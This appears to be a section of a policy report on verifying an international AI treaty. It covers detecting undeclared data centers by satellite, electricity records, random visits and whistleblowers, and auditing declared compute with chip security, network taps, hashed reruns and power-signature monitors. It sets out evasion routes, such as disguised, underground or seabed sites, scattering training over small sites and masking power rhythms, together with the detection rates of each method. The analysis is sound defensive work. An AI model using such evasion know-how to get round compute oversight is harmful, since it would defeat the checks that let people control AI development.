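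If construction took 20 months, as at Horinger, and training took two years, such a state would have to keep the project secret for nearly four years. At the 11 percent yearly rate from the historical record, outsiders would have about a 35 percent chance of discovering it in time. At 50 percent a year, they would have a 92 percent chance. The state could reduce the risk by pursuing a less ambitious goal, such as using a few hundred chips to adapt an open-weight model for cyberattacks.

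A private group would have even fewer chips and no government to protect it from the police. Two thousand H100s would cost around $60 million at the draft's price per chip, and perhaps twice that on the gray market. These chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the world's largest training runs had probably exceeded that size by early 2026. The group would also need people who knew how to train such a model, and most of them work for companies that would notice if they left.

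## Tests of methods for finding undeclared data centers

Inspectors' chances of finding hidden chips before a training run ends depend largely on what outsiders can see of the site. Researchers have started to test this with satellite images and electricity records. They use ordinary data centers and simulated sites because nobody has a set of secret AI data centers to test on.

### What gives a data center away

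Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a data center needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how a data center looks from above. Cooling towers are blocks with large round fans on top, chillers resemble shipping containers, and backup generators form rows of pale rectangles beside the main hall. The substation that supplies the power is usually a flat gray lot full of steel frames. A warehouse may have a similar roof, but it has trucks and loading bays around it.

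Thermal cameras can detect the heat from data centers. According to DataCentreNews UK, the satellite company SatVu says it can take thermal images day and night at a resolution of 3.5 meters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. But it warns that satellites probably can't distinguish an AI data center from an ordinary one, and may confuse either with other industrial buildings.

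Construction gives analysts more time, because most large data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation. The Federation of American Scientists study followed a 100-megawatt project in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearly complete only in August. At xAI's data center in Memphis, aerial photographs from the same spring showed 35 gas turbines, though the company's permits covered only 15. Outsiders detected this excess without entering the site, but they already knew where the data center was.

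Purchases and employees can also reveal a data center. The site needs transformers, cooling machinery and network equipment as well as chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends collecting information from suppliers, along with news reports and social media posts about unusual building work. According to the paper, these methods would probably work poorly against a well-hidden site with strict secrecy.

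### How the signals fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare what inspectors could see at sites of different sizes. The table combines their analysis with power estimates of 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which vary with how much of the cooling and other equipment they include.

| H100-equivalents | Power, megawatts | Typical cooling | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 | Long rows of towers or chillers | Other huge data centers, heavy industry |
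| 10,000 | 10–15 | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1–0.15 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses |

For a data center with 10,000 chips, the best clue is a cooling system that is too large for the building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square meters, but large cooling towers normally serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Because there are nearly six million smaller buildings, that 3 percent still amounts to more than 150,000, although many of them presumably have small rooftop units that look quite different from large towers.

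The mismatch disappears at 1,000 chips, because a data center of that size uses the same cooling equipment as a hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter container cooled by the kind of air-conditioning units found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

Steady power use also becomes less distinctive as facilities get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. An international inspectorate could realistically visit all of them. The same source estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and at that level cold stores and telephone exchanges also use power around the clock.

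### The satellite classifier

The main evidence for a detection limit comes from a test of a classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025 for recognizing data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, in a sample of known data centers, it recognized every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

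Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the total number of sites in the sample, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. At 95 percent confidence, finding ten sites out of ten would mean a true detection rate of at least 74 percent, while finding a hundred out of a hundred would mean at least 97 percent. The failures are just as uncertain, because a method that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also has no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier may start to fail anywhere in that range.

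They conclude that satellites and other methods can still find most unconcealed sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that. They acknowledge that this figure comes from a single analysis based on public information. Intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts, so they may well be able to find smaller sites.

Finding data centers is harder than classifying images of them. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* catalogs sites using satellite images, building permits and knowledge of how companies build them. Analysts normally need a lead to know which images to examine. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power. A treaty's inspectors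 could run a classifier over a whole country, but then its false positives among millions of ordinary buildings would matter as much as its success in recognizing data centers.

### Sites that someone is trying to hide

These results apply to owners who make no effort to hide. If owners actively conceal their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The hidden building in the running example is at the bottom of this range, with 10,000 chips and a power draw of about 14 megawatts. Satellites would probably find it if it looked like a data center, but its owner has disguised it, and nobody has published a test on disguised buildings.

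Underground sites are even harder to see from above. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise could help, but they have to be near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Digging is probably the most visible stage. Foreign intelligence services found Iran's mountain plant at Fordow before it began operating.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It would need roughly 150 megawatts, which existing undersea power cables can easily carry, and the sea would cool it. Satellites would be unlikely to detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. Microphones might work slightly better, but analysts would have trouble identifying the source of the noise.

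Repairs are the biggest obstacle to training AI models underwater. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians on land can replace a failed part or clean a cable, while existing underwater capsules stay sealed until a ship lifts them out. Installation would also be conspicuous, because only about 60 cable-laying ships exist and perhaps 20 to 30 of them could install the power cable. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underwater sites less likely than underground or disguised ones on land.

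### Searching electricity records for small sites

Satellites are of little use for finding a site with a few dozen chips, but the electric company may still notice it. In November 2026 Parshall studied whether American grid data could reveal a site of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. The study combines a federal survey of 6,436 commercial buildings, which represent 5.9 million nationwide, with hourly readings from 1,578 electricity meters and more detailed recordings from two California campuses.

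Sixteen H100s and their servers draw about 16 kilowatts. Cooling adds roughly 60 percent, for a total of 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes use. That would be obvious on a household's meter, but about 943,000 commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, so the amount alone would not be suspicious in a commercial building.

Inspectors can narrow the search by looking at how a building's power use varies over the day. Most businesses use much less power at night, whereas chips in training run all the time. Analysts measure this with the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power and is around 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for an AI site. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for the roughly 492,000 such buildings in the country, inspectors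 would have about 3,700 to check. The sample consists mostly of university and public buildings, so the real number could be quite different.

Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about the same as 16 chips. The utility, BC Hydro, cut theft by more than 80 percent by installing smart meters and comparing the power entering parts of its network with the amounts billed to customers. This method would miss a covert program that paid for its power, and a utility would have no commercial reason to investigate a paying customer.

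Measuring the power lines instead of the customers' meters works only fairly close to the site. Parshall added the load of a simulated 16-chip site to recordings from one campus and tested whether software could detect it switching on from total power, which does not depend on how the site is wired. At the main meter of a single building, the software succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of trials. On a line with nearly five times the load, it succeeded in at most a quarter of trials, and at the supply point for the whole campus it did no better than chance. A national search would therefore need measurements taken near hundreds of thousands of buildings.

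### Catching one site out of many

A cheater can spread one training run over many small sites. If each site shares a meter with a much larger business, electricity records may not reveal any of them, so inspectors have to visit buildings. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide 16 chips. Matching a normal run of 10^26 FLOP within two years would take about 130 such sites, each with 16 chips.

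The inspectors need to find only one, so the formula for random checks of plutonium containers applies here too. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site, it gives

235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/130)) ≈ 5,350 visits

That is fewer than 2,700 visits a year over two years. Each secret site has only a 2.3 percent chance of being visited, but the chance that none of the 130 is visited is 0.977^130, or about 5 percent. For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

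At this rate, inspectors would have an even chance of finding their first site within about six months. A cheater who hurried would still have about a 95 percent chance of being caught. Finishing in ten months instead of two years would take about 2.4 times as many sites, so inspectors would make fewer visits before the run ended, but each visit would be more likely to find a site. When inspectors are searching for a single building, by contrast, a shorter run usually lowers the chance of detection.

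Smaller training runs are much harder to detect, as the table shows. The first row gives the result of extending Parshall's method to the limit in the draft treaty.

| Training run | 16-chip sites needed | Visits a year for 95% | If a visit misses half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 91,000 | 260,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 48,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,600 | 5,300 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 530 |

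Random visits could therefore deter a fairly large run, but they could hardly enforce the draft's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. Better training methods would also let a cheater use the smaller runs in the table, which are harder to catch. If the compute needed for a forbidden model fell sixfold each year, a program that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 FLOP in about 15 months, and the inspectors' workload would grow ninefold.

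The visit counts assume that inspectors know how large the secret sites are. If they don't, they have to search larger buildings as well, and detecting a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 6,700 visits a year. Nobody has measured how often an inspector would overlook a few servers in a large factory. A site that is hard to find on the first visit will probably be hard to find on the second, which makes return visits less useful than the calculation assumes.

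The inspection numbers also measure only the chance of discovering the program, not the chance of stopping it. Finding one site leaves the other 129 running. Investigators could trace its suppliers, payments and network connections, but that takes time, and the rest of the program might finish before they find enough sites to stop it.

### False alarms

Inspectors could replace random visits with software that screens everyone's electricity records, if the software made few enough mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the 943,000 ordinary buildings that use at least as much power as a 16-chip site, it would raise about 9,400 false alarms each time it ran. If it ran every month and flagged different buildings each time, inspectors would have 113,000 buildings to visit in a year, nearly four times OSHA's total.

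How much this matters depends on how many secret sites there are. If there were only one, inspectors might have to check thousands of innocent businesses before finding it. If there were 130 and the screen flagged 117 of them, about one alarm in 80 would be real. Inspectors could then visit 250 flagged locations at random and have roughly a 95 percent chance of finding a secret site. In a country where nobody was cheating, every alarm would be false, and businesses would soon object to the visits.

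A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is not a pessimistic assumption. Parshall tested a very simple screen that flags any meter whose monthly energy use rises by a fifth and stays that high for six months. It flagged 17 of 804 ordinary meters, about 2 percent, and missed 17 to 26 percent of simulated AI sites on meters where the site should have stood out. Allowing for those misses nearly doubles the number of random visits needed.

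More sensitive equipment would not necessarily help. Many of the fast-detection tests aimed for about one false alarm a day on each power line. The United States has about 200,000 such lines, so this rate would produce about six million false alarms a month. Reducing that to one a month nationwide would require an error rate about six million times lower. Parshall thinks better methods could improve the results considerably, but no one has yet tested them on an ordinary utility's network.

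### Who controls the meters

Parshall assumes that nobody has falsified the electricity data, which is reasonable when the cheater is private and the government wants to catch it. The utility has no reason to help the cheater, inspectors can get warrants, and police can question the building's owner. Such a search may still miss a lot, even when the government cooperates. After China cracked down on Bitcoin mining in 2021, Cambridge University's data showed the country's share of world mining at almost nothing in August and 22 percent in September, which the university interpreted as a sign of significant underground activity.

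A government running its own covert program can give inspectors false readings or leave a military base out of the records. Foreign inspectors could insist on using their own instruments, but Parshall's tests suggest that the instruments would have to be close to the buildings. A 16-chip site accounts for less than 0.01 percent of the load on a 345-kilovolt line, while even very good billing meters have errors of about 0.1 percent. The study does not cover sites that generate their own electricity.

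Random visits face a similar problem. American officials might manage 2,700 a year in the United States, but China would be very unlikely to let foreign inspectors visit thousands of its factories.

Satellites can observe a country without its permission, so they are the main technical method against a government that refuses access. A major power would also have less need to scatter its chips in groups of 16. It could put tens of thousands in one disguised or underground site, where the evidence on detection is weakest. Inspectors with unfalsified grid data would have a good chance of finding a single site of 20,000 chips. Such a site would draw about 32 megawatts, and Parshall counts only around fifty American industrial sites that use enough power to conceal that much. Inspectors could visit all of them in a few months.

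### Informants, intelligence and money

A covert program also depends on people who could expose it. Even 130 small sites would need one or two full-time technicians for repairs, and electricians, building staff and internet providers might notice the equipment. Defectors and exiles exposed two of the six hidden projects in the historical record of secret weapons programs, and foreign intelligence exposed another two. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers.

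Nobody knows how often insiders would report a secret AI program, and any estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If three people know about each of the 130 sites, 390 in all, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so within two years is 54 percent. At the same rate, the chance for a single building with 50 carefully chosen employees is about 10 percent.

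The Soviet biological weapons program suggests a much lower rate. If it employed an average of 30,000 people during the 14 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, it had one defection that exposed it in 420,000 person-years of work. At that rate, the chance that one of the 390 people would expose the AI program in two years is 0.2 percent. Soviet scientists could rarely travel or speak to foreigners, so this estimate is probably too low for a private company in an open country. It may be more realistic for a government that can imprison people who talk.

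Electricity theft offers some evidence on how useful tips are. Parshall cites figures showing that five British suppliers in 2013 got 24 percent of their leads from tip-offs, police and similar sources, and 8 percent from data analysis. In Spain, the utility Endesa made 17,500 inspections after tips from the public in 2024 and found more than 3,500 cases of fraud, or about one for every five inspections. The Spanish rate measures how often tips are right, but not how many thefts go unreported. Most people would also find it easier to recognize a tampered meter than an illegal training run.

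Financial records should work best against private groups. Buying 2,000 H100s for $60 million or more leaves records with banks, customs, insurers and probably a lender, and an investigator can compare these with the buyer's declared business. A government can pay from a secret budget and tell its customs officers not to question the shipments. Its foreign suppliers still keep records, but a country that makes its own chips has fewer foreign suppliers.

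Spies can also watch for leading researchers who change jobs or stop publishing, and they can intercept messages between officials. Intercepting the computers' communications would probably reveal less, because most of the distinctive traffic in a training cluster stays inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining all these methods.

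Combining detection methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If satellites had a 50 percent chance of finding a site and informants had a 30 percent chance, the two together would have a 65 percent chance, provided that they were independent. But a government that goes to great trouble to disguise a building will probably also choose its staff carefully and hide its purchases. The chance of finding its site could therefore be much closer to the chance that its weakest precaution fails.

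## Engineering designs for checking declared data centers and researchers

A government that doubts it can hide a building may cheat in one that inspectors already know about. Suppose it declares a site with 100,000 H100s and reports that all of them answer questions from chatbot users. If it trains a forbidden model on a tenth of them, it has as many chips as the hidden building in the running example and would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same ten months. It would not need to buy chips secretly or disguise the cooling. Satellite images and electricity records would show only the AI data center it had declared.

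Inspectors can enter a declared site and install equipment, which they cannot do at a site they haven't found. Engineers need to find out what the chips did without exposing trade secrets or military work on the same machines.

### Four questions for inspectors

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed the basic design in 2023. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of the training between snapshots. Inspectors would later rerun short segments of the training to check that the recorded steps led from one snapshot to the next. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory, so that an operator could not withhold some from inspection.

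*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, develops this idea into a larger system, using earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so it would not enforce the draft treaty's rules on clusters of 16. Inspectors would have to answer four questions:

1. Did the operator really do the work it declared?
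2. Does that work obey the rules?
3. Did the declared chips do anything else?
4. Does the operator have other chips somewhere?

A sensible cheater will exploit whichever question the inspectors answer worst. If the inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation under three of the questions and 30 percent under the fourth, their chance of catching this cheater is about 30 percent. Baker and colleagues therefore describe six "layers". Inspectors could in principle use any one of them to answer all four questions, so a state that defeated one layer would still have to defeat the others.

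### Security features inside the chips

The first layer uses features that manufacturers build into AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could make the chip record its work and sign a certificate stating what code and data produced each model. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data. Inspectors could use it to test a model without being able to copy the model. The UK AI Security Institute has tried safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

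Certificates would cover the declared chips. To deal with undeclared ones, manufacturers could make chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a new license, so a hidden cluster would soon become useless. Most governments would object, because whoever issues the licenses could also switch off another country's chips.

This layer could give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip did, but only if the chip is secure. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after a sale. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips from each other's suppliers. Today's chips are therefore unlikely to withstand a determined government, although the features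 could become more useful if an agreement lasted long enough for manufacturers to redesign them.

### Devices attached to the chips

Two of the layers avoid relying on the AI chips by attaching separate devices, which both governments could examine before installation.

A network tap reads data passing through the cables between chips, servers or racks. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so the tap could detect a false declaration or an extra job. Engineers could add taps to existing data centers, but seeing all the traffic between individual chips would require redesigning some of the equipment beside the chips. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but miss more traffic. Inspectors can't read encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key, and sharing it creates a security risk.

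The other device-based layer uses sensors that measure power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips did and compare it with the declared jobs. Chips that draw more power than their jobs need, or jobs that take suspiciously long, would suggest hidden work. Sensors can't show whether a declared job was genuine, so inspectors also need trusted machines to rerun samples of the jobs. The estimates will always have some margin of error, so a small enough violation could go undetected.

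The most precise versions would need millions of devices, one for every chip. Using one per server rack would be much cheaper but less accurate. For undeclared chips, both layers depend on tracking chips from the factory until their owners destroy them, or on sealed servers that block forbidden work.

### Employees and intelligence services

The last three layers depend on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. A company that falsely declared its work would have to keep many employees quiet or keep them from finding out.

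In a whistleblower program, employees could see part of their employer's declaration in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. Someone who had spent three months training a model would notice if the declaration listed that time as customer service. Regular meetings with everyone would also make it harder to tell who had reported something. Interviews could expose people who don't intend to report anything, for example when two engineers give incompatible accounts of the same project. National intelligence services don't need the suspect state's cooperation. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

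Governments could set up all of this with little new technology, so it is the most readily available part of the system. Nobody knows how well it would work against a small, carefully chosen team under surveillance.

### Rerunning a random sample of the work

A record helps inspectors only if the operator can't secretly rewrite it later. Cankaya's design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* uses hashes to prevent this. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. An inspector who holds the hash can therefore check later whether a file is the original, without having seen it before.

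For a chatbot, the check would work roughly like this:

1. A network tap hashes the users' questions and the model's answers as they pass through the cable. It sends inspectors only the hashes.
2. The operator keeps the full text and declares which model produced each answer.
3. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching text to sealed machines inside its own building.
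4. The machines check the text against the hashes, then run the declared model on the same questions. The hardware doing the rerun never receives the original answers, so it can't simply copy them.
5. The machines compare the new answers with the recorded ones. They report whether the records passed, and the text and the model stay in the building.

Hashing the traffic as it happens is important because a hash proves only that the record hasn't changed since it was hashed. An operator who could choose what to hash could commit to a false record from the start.

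Cankaya wants at least three sets of sealed machines, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if all the sets agree on it. Neither government then has to trust the other's chips, which matters because there is no accepted way to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden flaw.

Suppose a fraction f of the records is false, and inspectors rerun n of them at random. If a rerun always exposes a false record, the chance of catching at least one is

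1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of records that are false | 10 audits | 100 audits | 1,000 audits | 10,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The total number of records hardly affects the chance of detecting false ones. If a site produces a million answers a day and 1 percent of the records are false, 1,000 reruns will almost certainly expose the operator. Those reruns repeat only 0.1 percent of the site's work, or 0.3 percent if three sets of machines each do all of them. An operator who falsified 0.1 percent of the records would have more than a one-in-three chance of escaping detection for a day at 1,000 audits a day, but less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping it for a week.

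Cankaya calls such an operator a "covert adversary". A treaty violator has to stay hidden on every attempt, unlike a hacker who doesn't mind being noticed and can keep trying until an attack works. If each day carried even an independent 1 percent chance of exposure, about 95 percent of ten-month programs would be caught.

An honest operator can fail a match because the same model can give slightly different answers when chips add numbers in a different order, or because equipment breaks. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads a day. If one honest record in 10,000 failed, a million reruns a day would produce 100 false accusations. The parties would have to learn the usual causes of error before the treaty began, and agree on an investigation procedure that reliably traces each failure to either a fault or the operator. Cankaya has not yet designed that procedure,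 which would be at least as much a political problem as a technical one.

Reruns also can't expose work that left no record. Cankaya proposes surrounding each group of chips with taps and requiring the operator to account for everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors could also leave no room for a hidden model by filling the chips' memory with random data and asking for pieces of it back. Filling the main memory of a large group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. The test works only if inspectors can tell from the response time that the data is in that memory. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's.

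### What power use reveals about the work

A power meter outside the operator's control might show whether a declared data center is training a model or answering users' questions. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then use less power while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Chips answering users' questions have no common cycle, because requests arrive at different times.

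Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this on simulated power data. Their software looks for a steady rhythm and follows it as it gradually speeds up or slows down. When the operator did not try to hide, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of honest periods. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, while utilities keep only hourly records. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

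A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would still produce about three false alarms a day at each honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined each day's evidence and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest work.

They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Most failed or made training much slower. The best one hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the daily test still caught 87 percent of those runs. Watching for longer would catch few of the others, because the evidence for nearly all of them did not build up over time. In a small experiment, the disguise also required 93 percent more compute for the same result. A ten-month run would then take about 19 months. At the 50 percent yearly detection rate used earlier, the delay alone would raise inspectors' chance of catching the program by other means from 44 to 67 percent.

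All of these detection rates come from a simulated data center. The simulation of training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the simulation of ordinary chatbot work and have not checked it against real data. Other repetitive jobs could cause false alarms. Equipment that smooths a site's power use, which some operators may install to protect the grid, could hide the rhythm unless inspectors put a meter closer to the chips. The method also detects training of any size, and the draft treaty would permit runs up to 10^24 FLOP with approval, so inspectors would still need to find out which run they had detected.

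Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Software learned the pattern of permitted work and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes in which the chip alternated between training and permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

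Two earlier systems that Kimpson cites learned to recognize AI training from examples and reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy. When training was disguised in ways they had not seen, detection fell as low as 43 percent. A monitor that learns only the permitted work seems better for a treaty, because inspectors can't list every trick in advance, but it needs a trustworthy recording of that work. If the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss training without any sign that it has failed. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every kind of corruption.

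False alarms could be the bigger obstacle in practice. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, though a single alarm is too little to estimate the rate well. Inspectors could wait until many chips raised alarms together, but nobody has yet tested the method on even a small cluster.

### Auditing a company's compute

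To verify limits on the pace of AI development, such as those Amodei proposes, inspectors would instead have to measure how a company divides its chips between research and other work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish this split, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check it.

Each company would log every job with its chip-hours, its user and, for research, its code and data. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into those that might make AI more capable and those that would not. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. In the proposal's example, a company cuts capabilities work from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent and uses most of the freed chips to serve customers.

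The public report would also describe a random sample of the supposedly harmless research projects, perhaps 30, chosen with probability proportional to their compute. If a tenth of that compute went to improving capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96 percent of the time. The auditor would still have to recognize the project, and the boundary between harmless research and capabilities research is vague even for honest researchers.

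Dean and Larsen think that their basic scheme would fail against a company with a strong motive to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20 percent for capabilities work might really be using 26 percent. It would still have cut that work by about 60 percent, which is enough for a slowdown.

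The same error would be far too large for a treaty with a strict training limit. For a company with a million H100s, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in seven weeks. Even a 1 percent error would leave 10,000 chips unaccounted for, as many as the hidden building holds. The scheme also relies on legal penalties for executives who sign false reports, and a government running its own covert program would not enforce them.

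In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, Clymer argues that current hardware prototypes for checking declared work are too imprecise to slow training much. According to a later note, better prototypes are probably feasible at short notice.

### Readiness and cost

Estimates of how soon inspectors could use these methods vary mostly because they concern different methods.

| Method | How soon | Source |
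|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in person and installing cameras | Immediately, if states grant access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | With relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Sealed processors added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test, then installation | Scher and Thiergart |
| Taps and sealed rerun machines | Weeks or months to deploy, as a design goal | Cankaya |
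| Secure features in new AI chips | Longer, possibly after replacing millions of chips | Baker and colleagues |

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They thought more access could often make up for missing technology. If inspectors may walk through a data center and watch its cables, they have less need for chips that can prove their own compliance. But this is the kind of access governments most want to avoid.

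One of the more promising proposals would prevent forbidden work instead of detecting it. Operators would divide a site into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger amounts of data that groups normally exchange in training. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. A new training method that needed less communication would weaken this safeguard.

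Cankaya's timetable assumes that engineers can build the system from parts already on sale. The parts exist, but the complete system still needs testing, including by people who try to break it. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya's report on a two-day workshop of about 40 people, describes a field that is "still tiny" and short of talent and money, with its technical demonstrations at an early stage. A crash effort by governments could presumably move much faster, but it couldn't skip the testing.

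Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. These are targets for political acceptance, and nobody has built the system and measured its cost. For the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at $30,000 each, 1 percent would be about $6 billion and 10 percent about $60 billion. Even the lower figure is 40 times what the IAEA spent on verification in 2022, though much of it would be a one-time expense. A new international agency funded like the IAEA could not afford it, but companies that spend hundreds of billions on chips could.

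### Checking researchers

Research is harder to monitor than large training runs because much of it needs few chips. According to a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, developers used less than 8 H100-equivalents to create about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty would let people keep 16 without registering them. Small experiments can mislead, so a covert team would eventually need more chips, but it could make a lot of progress first.

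*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 possible ways to enforce a research ban but leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. Many of these methods concern people rather than machines. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough that monitoring them is conceivable. Scher guesses that making the work illegal would by itself cut the research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. If 20,000 people do such research today, the remaining effort would be equivalent to the work of 200 to 2,000 of them.

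Inspectors would interview leading researchers about what they had worked on since the ban began. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the facilities they visit. An official from the researcher's own country might attend to prevent abuse by the foreign inspectors, but few people would admit to working on a secret government project in front of an official from that government.

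Companies likely to do forbidden research would also have to keep records of meetings, code changes and chip use, and hand over selected ones on request. Inspectors could compare these records with the products the company released. Intelligence services could search financial data for unexplained hiring or chip rentals. A company can forge its own records fairly easily, but it's harder to make them match its bank payments and what dozens of employees remember.

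Whistleblowers could receive money and protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests adding asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which might matter more than money to someone inside a state program. Scher considers whistleblowing and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find covert projects. Whistleblowing is also among the least intrusive, because it does not require watching researchers who have done nothing wrong.

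Some other methods would considerably change how researchers work. Inspectors might work permanently inside AI companies, as resident inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers might have to use computers with monitoring software, leave their phones outside the laboratory, register their plans before starting and submit their results before publishing. Scher would let AI systems read most of the code and documents and report only likely violations to a human. This would protect some privacy, as long as nobody could reprogram the systems to look for other things, such as political opinions.

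Lie detectors show how such monitoring could hurt innocent people. American intelligence agencies require polygraph tests for their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose 20 of 20,000 researchers belong to a secret project, and a test flags 90 percent of those 20 but also 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 18 guilty people and 999 innocent ones. Scher suggests using weak signals like this only to prompt further investigation, but an investigation can damage a career even if it finds nothing.

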